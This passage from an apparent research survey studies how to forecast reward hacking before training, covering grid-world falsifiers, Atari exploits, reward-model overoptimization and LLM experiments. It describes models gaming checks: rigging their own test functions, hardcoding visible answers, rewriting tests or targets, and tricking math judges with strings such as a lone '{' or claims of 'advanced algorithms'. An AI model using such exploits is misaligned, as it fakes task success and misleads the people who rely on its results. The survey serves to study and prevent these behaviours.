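At +5 the agents behave the same way, but because they explore too little, not because the reward is flawed. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode, so the agents almost never got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng reports first mistaking this for reward hacking. A falsifier would correctly find no exploit at +5, but the trained agent would still surprise the designer. The fix is to make the agent explore more and leave the reward unchanged. A falsifier with a weaker optimizer might have predicted the agents' behavior better, because an optimizer that keeps refining its first success could also have got stuck in the pit.

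The search also needs to score each trajectory the way the learner will value it, which includes using the same discount. Value iteration did this, but a falsifier that simply adds up the rewards uses no discount. Without a discount, the goal is worth 9.3 and the pit is worth P − 0.3, so the pit is better only if P is above 9.6. With the discount, the pit is better from 7.77 upwards. If the designer set P to 9, a search on undiscounted returns would find no exploit, yet the learner's best policy would be to jump into the pit.

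Twenty-five squares are few enough for a learner to visit them all. In a larger environment, an optimizer may reach places that the learner practically can't. Suppose an exploit requires ten exact choices in a row, each from four actions. An agent that starts out acting at random will make them in about one attempt in a million (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). If each correct choice earns slightly more reward, the agent can learn the sequence piece by piece, but if the reward comes only at the end, the agent will probably never reach it. When a falsifier returns a counterexample, researchers should therefore check whether the reward rises along the way, because training is much more likely to find the same exploit if it does.

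### Which exploit wins

When a reward has more than one exploit, the search may return a different exploit from the one training settles on. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) came across this in *Back to Basics* while training neural networks to play Atari games with an evolution strategy, a simple black-box optimizer related to CMA-ES. In each round, it makes 798 copies of a network with random changes to its 1.7 million weights, plays one game with each copy, and averages the best 50 to form the next network.

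In the game Qbert, the player hops between platforms to complete a level. The optimizer found two ways to exploit the score. In one, the agent waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the edge, and the enemy follows and dies. The agent loses a life but gets enough points for the kill to earn a new one, so it can keep repeating the trick.

In the other, the agent completes the first level and then hops, apparently at random. The game doesn't advance to the next level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million. The researchers could not explain why. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of such anecdotes, adds that the enemy trick was already a known bug. Even Qbert's original developers did not know about the blinking platforms, though they had worked on a different version.

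The results varied a lot between runs. Three runs with the same settings and score function produced networks that averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. A more specialized evolution strategy from OpenAI, which the researchers ran on the same networks, reached at most 12,775 points in three runs, far too few to have used the million-point bug. A designer who ran a single search on Qbert could easily have missed the bug. If they had found it, they still couldn't have predicted whether the next run would use it.

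Even the network that had learned the Qbert bug triggered it in only 8 of 30 test games, which differed slightly in how they began. A falsifier needs to trigger the bug only once, but a learner strengthens behaviour according to its average return. This makes little difference in Qbert, because a million points in each of 8 games out of 30 still averages about 267,000 per game. An exploit that scores less when it works could easily average less than playing the game as intended.

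The training setup also affects what a learner prefers. Many reinforcement learning programs for Atari clip rewards, so that a large bonus counts no more than a small one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not clip them, and noticed that their agents favoured large bonuses, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, their best agent hit the valuable mother ship every time it appeared. A search that uses the raw score might return a rare, large bonus that a learner with clipped rewards has little reason to pursue.

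Reinforcement learning agents can also differ from one another in whether they learn an exploit. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, rewarded agents in the game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents exploited a simulator bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level, and others learned to fly.

Evolution and reinforcement learning sometimes find similar behavior. In Breakout, the best agent that Chrabaszcz and colleagues evolved made a hole in one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, much like the best reinforcement learning agents. But this is a good strategy rather than an exploit, and most of their Breakout runs never found it.

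A designer can rely on a weaker version of this premise. If they run several searches from different starting points and fix every exploit they find, the one the policy would learn in training only has to be among them.

### Planners as a quick test of a reward

Roboticists already try out rewards on fast planners before training, mainly to get the behaviour they want. Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, released MuJoCo MPC, a program in which a user changes the terms of an objective with sliders and immediately sees how a simulated robot responds. They suggest using it to design tasks that people can then rebuild in other software. Its simplest planner works like this:

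1. Take the current plan, which is a short series of controls.
2. Make many copies of it with random changes.
3. Simulate the original and all the copies, and keep the best.
4. Carry out the start of that plan, then begin again from the robot's new position.

Each update takes between 1 and 20 milliseconds on one processor. If a reward meant for walking also rewards lying on the floor and kicking, the designer might see this within seconds. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023) used the same software to act on rewards written by a language model, partly because replanning so often lets a user correct the robot as it moves. Reddy and colleagues similarly argue that their synthetic trajectories are a safer way to debug a learned reward than deploying an agent and watching it.

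The main weakness of these planners is that they look only a fixed time ahead. The robot on a line gets 1 for each forward step and 10 at position 10. If it plans one step ahead, it walks straight to the goal, and the reward looks fine. If it plans three steps ahead, it does the same until position 9. There, stepping straight to the goal earns 11, but stepping back and then forward twice earns 12. So it steps back, returns to position 9, and faces the same choice again. If it breaks ties by moving forward and knows when the episode ends, it keeps moving back and forth beside the goal until the last step and earns the maximum of 65.

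Planning three steps ahead is enough here because the exploit yields reward almost immediately. A boat that plans a few seconds ahead would probably keep circling if it started in the lagoon, but it might never leave the race course to get there.

The choice of planner also affects the behaviour found. *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* used a derivative-based planner for walking robots, because it gives smoother movements, and random sampling for handling objects, because it explores better when the score changes abruptly. Howell and colleagues expect a learned policy's movements to be more regular and repetitive than a planner's. A planner can therefore show that a reward permits some odd behaviour, but the trained robot may well exploit the same fault in another way.

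### How strong the search has to be

Policies sometimes start to exploit a reward only once they are capable enough. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty rewards in four simulated environments and trained networks of different sizes on them. The largest network was 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment. In five of the nine cases, the policies ended up with a low true reward, and in four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

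One of the four involved cars joining a motorway. The designer wants short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones kept their car stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed because most of the cars were already on the motorway and merging no longer slowed them, but the stopped car never completed its journey. A search limited to small networks would have missed this exploit.

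A falsifier that searches over control inputs might do better than a small network, because stopping a car takes only one constant command. Nobody seems to have tried this on Pan and colleagues' rewards. Other exploits may need finer control. When Pan and colleagues let the cars choose their acceleration more precisely, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell, so a falsifier with coarse control points could miss the more harmful behaviour.

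Looking at ordinary episodes would not have helped much either, because the proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together across a policy's episodes, even when the policy was exploiting the proxy.

For language models, the simplest search is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers to a prompt and a reward model selects the highest-scoring one. The language model's weights don't change, so a designer can do this before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning on the same reward models. A large reward model stood in for human judgment and provided the "gold" score. Smaller models trained on its choices served as proxies.

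If *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall, so pushing the proxy score too far eventually makes the answers worse. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

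At the same divergence, reinforcement learning gained less and over-optimized less than best-of-n sampling. But the two methods look much more alike when compared by how the gold score changes as the proxy score rises. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores and reaches a somewhat higher peak gold score. A designer could therefore use sampling to estimate roughly when higher proxy scores will stop indicating better answers during training. This is probably the best evidence that a search without training can predict the effects of training, although it concerns average quality and not any particular exploit.

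Sampling also quickly becomes impractical as the divergence grows. The divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 10 for 60,000 samples. Reaching 20 would take more than a billion samples per prompt.

How much training those samples can replace depends on the task. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models to write programs that draw pictures, and estimated by extrapolation that the model from early in training would need about a million samples to match what reinforcement learning achieved within 1,000 steps. Earlier work on mathematics had put the number of samples at 100 to 1,000. By comparison, the language model hackers that attacked verifiers had at most 45 attempts per task.

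### What theory says about a small search

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a limit on how much a search of a given size can exploit. They treat a proxy score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. When a search picks the highest-scoring of *n* answers, it tends to pick one with a large positive error. If the typical size of the errors is σ, then the score of the chosen answer overstates its quality, on average, by at most

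σ √(2 log n),

plus any constant bias. With σ = 1, the limit is 2.8 for 45 attempts and 5.3 for a million. In other words, making more than 20,000 times as many attempts doesn't quite double it. If the actual errors grew like this limit, a small search would already reveal about half of what a very large one could exploit.

However, the result assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, and bugs in reward code often violate this assumption. The Qbert bug, for example, gives nearly a million points where ordinary play gives thousands. If one attempt in 10,000 finds a bug like that, 45 attempts have less than a 0.5% chance of finding it, while a million are practically certain to. So the small search would most likely miss the problem entirely instead of finding half of it.

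The other difficulty is that reinforcement learning reacts to the scores it gets. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that use earlier attempts to choose new ones, but only if the errors remain as well behaved given everything the search has seen. They say the result does not cover training in which the policy keeps changing along with the scores, because this condition can then fail. This is a serious gap, since a policy that earns reward from an error will produce more answers with that error.

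Afrin and Shihab also tried to calculate a guaranteed limit for real mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of answers. The guarantee was valid but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would need around 100,000 pairs.

For reward models trained on human comparisons, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization the data can support. Let M be the number of comparisons, *p* the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and D the allowed divergence. The true reward can then improve by at most

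σ √(2 min{D, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is now the spread of true quality among answers. The improvement depends on whichever is smaller, the amount of optimization or the amount of information in the data. Once D passes roughly log(pM), further optimization risks following the reward model's errors. For best-of-n sampling, this happens when *n* is around three times pM. So if the data contain few relevant comparisons, even a modest search can get to the point where higher scores no longer mean better answers. The predicted pattern fitted their experiments closely, but these used best-of-n sampling and a method that shifts the starting model's answers towards higher scores, not a full reinforcement learning run.

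Some evidence from robots suggests that small searches expose errors. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. A verifier scored several candidate actions, and as the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured actions the verifier had overrated. With 75 candidates, picking at random but giving higher-scoring actions better odds helped only modestly.

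### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run an optimizer on a reward before training and then compared its exploits with those of the policy trained on that reward. Jueng's grid world comes closest, but it was solved exactly, which is infeasible in large environments. Deng and colleagues forecast when exploiting takes over, not whether a search and a policy find the same exploits.

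The experiment would not be hard to design. Pan and colleagues' nine rewards would be a good start, because each comes with a true reward to check against, and four of them led to no misalignment and so would test for unnecessary warnings. For each reward, researchers could then do the following:

1. Fix the environment, the discount and any clipping, and use the same settings for search and training.
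2. Run random sampling, CMA-ES, a planner and a language model that can read the reward code. Give each of them several runs at 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the simulated steps that training will use.
3. Publish the exploits and a ranked prediction before training starts, much as Metoyer published a prediction about the reset action.
4. Train at least ten policies per reward, with networks of several sizes.
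5. Ask people who don't know which trajectories came from the search to sort all of them into types of exploit.

The two most important measures would then be recall, the share of the policies' exploits that the search had found, and precision, the share of the search's exploits that any policy went on to use. With low precision, designers would spend time fixing faults that no policy would have exploited. Low recall would be worse, because designers would start training with exploits they didn't know about.

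The researchers would have to leave out failures like the one with a pit reward of 5, where the policy earns less than an honest solution. Otherwise they would count these failures as exploits the search missed, even though the reward has no such exploits. They would also need many more than nine rewards. If policies exploited 20 rewards and the search found the right exploit in 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for recall would still run from 68% to 99%.

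It would be useful to include a language model that reads the reward code and guesses the exploit without running anything. If its guesses were as accurate as the search's results, designers could skip the simulations.

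## Forecasts tested against the training of language models

Several research groups have tried to forecast how a language model will exploit its reward, and have then trained the model to check their forecasts. All of them planted the exploits or took them from earlier work instead of searching for them. Their experiments therefore test whether someone who already knows about an exploit can predict if training will spread it, and how soon.

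Most of them trained their models with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, often 8 or 16. The algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and makes the above-average attempts more likely. An attempt's advantage is this difference, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. An exploit can therefore spread only if the model happens to produce it and it earns more than the group's average.

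### Counting hacks and dating their onset

Researchers can measure a model's hack rate throughout training, and the onset is the step at which it passes a chosen threshold.

To count hacks, researchers need a second check that has no effect on training. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that involves combining numbers to reach a target. The model edits two files, one that holds the puzzle and its answer and one that tests the answer. An attempt is a hack if the test passes but the answer doesn't solve the original puzzle. A few lines of arithmetic can check this, so the count is exact.

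Ordinary programs are harder to classify. In one of their environments, Deng and colleagues left a loophole that lets the model write the function that tests its own code, and they count a rigged test function as a hack even if the code is correct. In the other, the model can see a few example tests, and they count a program as a hack only if it passes all of these and fails every hidden test. This avoids counting honest mistakes as hacks. In EleutherAI's early reinforcement learning runs, many apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that a weak verifier had missed.

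The thresholds for onset also differ. Deng and colleagues use the first step at which half the attempts are hacks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) requires a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) requires a rise of at least 5 percentage points, also at two evaluations in a row. So the reported onset may fall early in the spread of hacking in one experiment and near the end of it in another.

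### Hidden words and their base rates

The simplest of these experiments appear in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). The company's researchers rewarded Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. In one set of runs, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest. The researchers measured each word's base rate, the share of stories that contained it before training. They then trained the model for 100 steps, with 128 attempts per step.

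| Hidden word | Base rate | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Each doubling of the base rate above about 1% saved three to five steps. Prime Intellect concluded that rare exploits still spread, but slowly. It described this pattern after the runs and did not use it to forecast new ones.

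The rarest words took longer than steady growth would explain. If the odds of using a word grow by the same factor at every step, the times for "forgotten" and "midnight" both imply a factor of about 1.25. At that rate, "ocean", "copper" and "Tuesday" would have needed about 24, 25 and 28 steps. They probably took longer because the model can't learn from a word it hasn't used. A word with a base rate of 0.16% appears in fewer than one batch in five.

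The lowest base rates are also rough estimates. All six percentages match whole numbers out of 640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared once in the initial sample, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. "Tuesday" also differs from "copper" in how easily it fits the story. The model could add a copper key to a forest story, but it had to tell a different kind of story to mention Tuesday, and words such as "iron" and "seven" became more common as "Tuesday" did.

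In another set of runs, the hidden word was always "silver" and the prompt set a writing task with a list of constraints, such as exactly five sentences and no commas. The training reward was

(1 − w) × V + w × H,

where V is the score for the constraints, H is 1 if the text contains "silver" and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight. The prompt and the hidden reward stayed the same while the researchers changed how they calculated V. When a text had to meet every constraint to score at all, the model almost never earned V, and "silver" reached half of the texts in 38 steps. When only the easiest constraint counted, every text earned V from the start, and it took 47 steps. But when V was the average over seven constraints, which the model could improve gradually, it took 77. If all the attempts in a group get the same V, because the task is too hard or too easy, only the hidden word separates them.

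### Simulating the training run

Deng and colleagues tried to forecast the onset from the whole training recipe, meaning the starting model, the order of the prompts, the number of attempts per prompt and the learning rate. They collected 325 training runs on LeetCode programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each environment had one planted loophole. In the main environment, the model is told in the prompt that a function called run_tests will check its solution but isn't shown that function, so it can write its own version, which the verifier then runs.

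Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a table. For each prompt, the table holds the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or something else. A simulation goes like this:

1. Sample the starting model on every prompt (1,024 times each in the main environment) to fill in the table.
2. Take the prompts that the recipe schedules for the next step and draw an imaginary group of attempts for each from the table.
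3. Compare each attempt's reward with its group's average, as GRPO does.
4. Update the probabilities for every prompt, including the prompts outside this batch.
5. Repeat until training ends, then rerun the whole simulation many times to get a range of onsets.

The update has roughly the form

new state ∝ α × old state + β,

where α strengthens or weakens what the model already does on a prompt and β adds new tendencies. Both depend on what happened on the other prompts in the batch, because a model that earns reward by rigging the tests for one problem becomes more likely to rig them for others. SimHack learns these influences from real training runs, called reference runs.

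For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten reference runs of one recipe on the smaller model. They then forecast the onset for eight recipes on the larger model and compared the forecasts with ten real runs of each. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave a larger error, 23.5%, because the onset varies so much from run to run. SimHack also ranked the recipes well by how soon hacking would take over, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

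One of the eight recipes makes these averages look better than they should. It has a lower learning rate than the others, and both methods have an error of exactly zero on it, presumably because most of its runs never reached the onset and were counted as reaching it at the last step. Without this recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%, which is still good.

Deng and colleagues used SimHack to pick four prompt orders that it predicted would delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. Putting easy prompts first, which is common practice, tended to make hacking start earlier. They suggest this is because the hard prompts then come at the end, when few honest attempts succeed and hacks have little competition.

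The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while one run of the larger model took about 49. A designer therefore saves computation only when comparing at least three recipes.

### Why base rates predict some onsets and not others

Prime Intellect found that base rates predict how soon a word takes over. Deng and colleagues, citing that work, found that a model with a higher initial hack rate can take much longer to reach the onset of hacking than one with a lower rate. They also found that the same starting model can reach it at very different times under different training recipes. Most of this disagreement is explained by differences in the designs of the two studies.

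In the forest runs, only the word changed, while the model, prompt and training settings stayed the same. The base rates varied by a factor of more than 500, so they could easily outweigh everything else. Deng and colleagues instead varied the models and the recipes.

Their exploit also competes directly with honest work, because a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward. Lyu and colleagues give the advantage of a rewarded attempt in a group of eight as

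√(7(1 − q) / (8q)),

where q is the share of attempts that earn the reward. If a hack is the only rewarded attempt, its advantage is about 2.5. If six of the eight attempts earn the reward, it is about 0.5. A model that hacks often but also solves most problems may thus learn to hack more slowly than one that rarely does either.

Prime Intellect's runs with "silver" support this explanation. The base rate was presumably the same in all of them, since the prompts were identical, yet the time "silver" took to reach half of the texts doubled from 38 steps to 77. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and a forecast needs both the base rate and the advantage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines them in a formula borrowed from population genetics. It calculates the change in a behaviour per batch by multiplying a constant for the training recipe, the behaviour's prevalence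 before reinforcement learning, and its average advantage. On data from 318 training runs, the developers predicted changes in behaviour better with this formula than with prevalence alone. However, the behaviours included habits like unnecessary formatting, which are much more common than most exploits.

Very low base rates remain a problem for any such formula. Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models on their number puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had cheated unprompted in 1.2% of them. After this fine-tuning, all the models still had hack rates near zero. But during reinforcement learning, the hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B rose to 80–90%, while that of Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. Removing the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data kept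 Qwen2.5-7B near zero too. Perhaps the models' initial rates differed by amounts too small to measure.

Prime Intellect also has not shown that every rare exploit eventually spreads. Its rarest word turned up about once in 640 stories. Lyu and colleagues looked for 14 known exploits in 174,760 answers from their starting model and found 19 instances in total, or about one in 9,000 answers. When they trained this model without planting any habits, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two results. In a simple game, whether an agent learned a new action depended on the expected number of groups of attempts that contained a success with that action. The agent kept its old habit if this number was below a threshold and learned the new action thoroughly if it was above. A longer run contains more groups, so an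 exploit that has not spread after 300 steps might still do so after 3,000.

### Forecasting which exploit comes first

Lyu and colleagues carried out the closest test so far of whether measurements before training can predict what a policy will exploit. Their verifier is a language model, called the judge, that compares an answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The researchers took 14 such patterns from earlier work and measured how often the starting policy produces each one (its propensity) and how often the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per training step, they calculated

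exposure = 256 × propensity × acceptance rate,

which is roughly how many times per step the pattern will earn a reward at the start of training.

In one run, 2.1% of the policy's attempts included a claim that its "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim 61% of the time, so its exposure was 3.3. The judge accepted an empty appeal to "theorems" more often, 90% of the time, but this appeal appeared in only 0.6% of attempts, so its exposure was about 1.4. Lyu and colleagues forecast that the claim about algorithms would take hold first, at around step 82, and it did take hold first, but at step 60.

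Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure was the first to take hold in all 12. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was first in six, and the one with the highest propensity in two. Lyu and colleagues then set up six more runs in which ranking the patterns by exposure and by one of its two factors gave different forecasts, which they recorded before training. The forecasts based on exposure were correct in all six, and each onset fell within the predicted range. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule and forecast which would take hold first instead. Three of these forecasts were correct.

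A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. On easy problems, no exploit took hold in any run, as the advantage formula would suggest.

The judges' flaws were real, but the researchers taught the policy to exploit them through fine-tuning. In the main runs, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples contained the 14 patterns. The six later runs used two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, which is closer to what might end up in real data by accident. All the runs used the same policy with 1.5 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well exposure works for larger models.

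Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six later runs, another pattern had replaced the first by step 300. As the first pattern spreads to most groups, it raises the average reward, and then only a pattern the judge accepts even more often has an advantage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) warns of a related problem with audits, most of which test a verifier on a fixed set of answers. One verifier rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. Nobody has yet measured this effect directly during reinforcement learning.

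Deng and colleagues' second environment suggests another limit. Most of the programs that passed only the visible examples were ordinary incorrect solutions, and few had the answers written into the code. Yet writing in the answers took over during training. Exposure might well have favoured the incorrect solutions, since they earned rewards more often at first. Presumably the model could learn to copy the visible answers on nearly any problem, while each incorrect solution passed by luck.

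### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

Measuring a propensity requires seeing the exploit at least a few times. EleutherAI tried to estimate much lower rates with importance sampling. Suppose a model starts its reasoning with a certain phrase once in a million attempts, and then exploits the verifier in 20% of those cases. Rather than wait for the phrase, a researcher can insert it, measure the 20% and multiply by one in a million. To cover many phrases, a second model writes the openings, and the estimate is the average of

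E × p(y) / q(y),

where E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 if not, p(y) is the probability that the model under study would write opening y, and q(y) is the probability that the second model would. The second model was a copy of the first, fine-tuned on exploits with no reasoning attached, so its reasoning still sounded natural to the original.

The coding problems contained planted exploits and hints about them. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning had produced little hacking on such problems. It trained GPT-OSS-20b on examples of some exploit types and measured how often the model used other types. To check the estimates, it also ran 64 ordinary attempts per problem at several points in training.

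The early estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate of exploits was about three in a billion, while the actual rate was about three in 10,000. The estimates became reasonable only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and some later probability estimates were above 100%.

The model's reasoning explains the early errors. Of 56 exploits at one early checkpoint, 35 came from reasoning that contained no word like "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model was trying to solve the problem and happened to write something the verifier wrongly accepted. The inserted openings all led toward deliberate cheating, so they did not cover the most common way exploits arose.

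The trend in the estimates was more useful. EleutherAI fitted a slope to the first few checkpoints to forecast which exploit types would pass a rate of 10%. The slopes correctly separated the six cases that did from the ten that didn't. But eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI had fine-tuned on other material, so the test mostly showed that the slopes could distinguish a model trained to cheat from models that weren't. EleutherAI acknowledges this and adds that two negative cases from the model trained to cheat are too few to support a firm conclusion.

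### Questioning the model during training

Beigi and colleagues looked for warning signs in a model's answers to questions about exploits. They call the ability they measured PRIME (unrelated to Prime Intellect). They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with a weak test suite that had three planted loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test expects.

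At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of programs that pass the weak tests but fail the full ones. They asked the model whether each program solves the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers. The score is the share of programs for which all three answers get a high grade.

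The score passed 0.35 at around step 124, and the hack rate reached the onset threshold of 25% at around step 164. The score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, those with high scores averaged 37% only 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with low scores. Ordinary training logs may give much less warning. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), language models that read such logs forecast reward curves poorly and could not reliably identify failing runs in advance.

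However, three quarters of the steps before the onset had passed by step 124, so the method can help decide when to stop a run but comes too late to help a designer choose a reward. The researchers also chose the threshold of 0.35 after seeing the results, although they report the same order of events for nearby values.

A high score is a warning of hacking only while the reward still has the loophole. The score measures whether the model understands an exploit, and a model can understand an exploit without using it. When Beigi and colleagues switched to a correct reward at about step 180, the hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, while the score stayed at about 0.73. When they later restored the flawed reward, hacking reached the onset threshold again after 22 steps.

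### Adding a falsifier

All of these forecasts start from a list of exploits, and a falsifier could supply that list. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) comes close to doing this for verifiers. Its prototype feeds unusual outputs to a flawed verifier and a strict one and records where their verdicts differ. This can reveal, for example, a mathematics checker that accepts the first number in a response regardless of the final answer.

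Lyu and colleagues' results suggest how well a falsifier could forecast the first exploit on its own. A search with access only to the judge would favour the answers the judge accepts most often, and that choice correctly predicted the first exploit in six of their 12 runs. This is much better than picking one of 14 patterns at random, but it is weak support for the premise that an optimizer and a learner settle on the same exploits. Predictions based on the acceptance rate were wrong in all four runs with a blocked pattern.

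The missing information is how often the starting policy already does something similar, which takes little computation to collect. Lyu and colleagues measured the propensities with 4,000 samples, about 5% of the attempts in one training run. A designer could run a falsifier, group its counterexamples by type, write a detector for each type and count how often the starting policy triggers it. It would then make more sense to fix the exploits in order of exposure than in order of reward.

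The other methods offer little help with exploits that never turn up in the sample. EleutherAI's early estimates were far too low, and SimHack needs reference runs in which a model has already begun to hack. Both also need a way to recognise the exploit. If a policy found a loophole that Deng and colleagues' detectors didn't cover, SimHack would not record it as a hack and could not forecast its spread.

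The search method may also affect which exploits are found. The hackers in hacker–fixer loops are told to cheat the verifier, so they probably tend to find deliberate exploits. EleutherAI's early exploits were mostly accidental. A search might find accidental exploits more easily by collecting many honest attempts from a weak model and checking which ones the verifier wrongly accepts.

Countdown-Code shows that even a complete list of exploits would not be enough to predict which one a model will use. A model can earn full reward by changing the target number to one it can reach or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. A falsifier that could edit both files would probably find both exploits quickly. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning alone, and it changed the target in all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-7B, which they first trained on o4-mini's solutions,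 rewrote the test in nearly all of its hacks.

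## What a search that finds nothing shows

When a falsifier finds no exploits, the designer still has to decide whether to start training. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) describes what can be concluded from a search that finds no violation as an important open question. A guided search is fast because it tests some parts of the input space much more than others, so it is hard to conclude anything about the parts it skipped.

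### Violations that some tools never find

ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition for falsification tools, gives some idea of how misleading an empty search can be, because many tools search for violations of the same requirements. Each tool gets ten runs per requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per run. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives results for two versions of the competition. In the first, each tool uses its own encoding of the input signals, and in the second, the format is fixed. The table shows, for three requirements, how many of each tool's ten runs found a violation in the first version.

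| Requirement | Random sampling | ARIsTEO | ConBO-LS | FReaK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: a car's speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| CC4: the last two of five cars in a chase regularly move at least 8 apart | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| SC: the pressure in a steam condenser stays between 87 and 87.5 | Not run | 0 | 0 | 10 |

FReaK needed an average of about 5 simulations for AT1, 177 for CC4 and 45 for SC. ConBO-LS, a form of Bayesian optimization, was at a disadvantage because it spread its 1,500 simulations over all of a model's requirements (ten for the car). ARIsTEO had the full budget for each requirement but found nothing.

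At least one tool broke each of the 22 requirements in this version of the competition, so whenever a tool found nothing in ten runs, it had missed a violation. In ordinary use, searches that find nothing have probably missed a violation less often, because the organisers presumably prefer requirements that can be broken.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which FReaK did not take part. No tool broke the steam condenser requirement that year, and an engineer who saw only the 2026 results could easily have concluded that the controller was safe. ARIsTEO again found nothing on AT1 or CC4. Two new tools did well in the fixed-format version. CRLFal, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to search, broke AT1 in all ten runs and CC4 in eight, with at most 100 simulations per run. GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to generate inputs,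 broke AT1 with its first simulation every time.

The same tool can also give different results from one year to the next. Under requirement AT6b, if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the car must stay below a speed of 50 for the first eight seconds. ARIsTEO found a violation in five of ten runs in 2025 and in none in 2026, although the two reports describe its settings in the same words. Random sampling found a violation in every run, after about 250 simulations on average.

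Whether a search finds a violation also depends on how the inputs are encoded. Another requirement (AT51) is that whenever the car shifts into first gear, it must stay there for 2.5 seconds. Random sampling found a violation in one run out of ten with one encoding and in all ten with the other, where it needed only about 20 simulations. A designer searching for reward exploits must also choose how to turn a list of numbers into actions, and a bad choice alone could cause the search to find nothing.

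### Estimating how much of the input space is bad

Pedrielli and colleagues designed their algorithm, Part-X, to give a useful answer even when it finds no violation. It estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement:

1. Simulate some inputs spread over the whole space. Fit a Gaussian process to the results, which is a statistical model of the kind that Bayesian optimization uses.
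2. Simulate more inputs where the model predicts low robustness or is very uncertain.
3. If even a pessimistic prediction is above zero everywhere in a region, label the region as satisfying the requirement. If even an optimistic one is below zero everywhere, label it as violating.
4. Cut each undecided region in two, and repeat the process in each half with a separate model.
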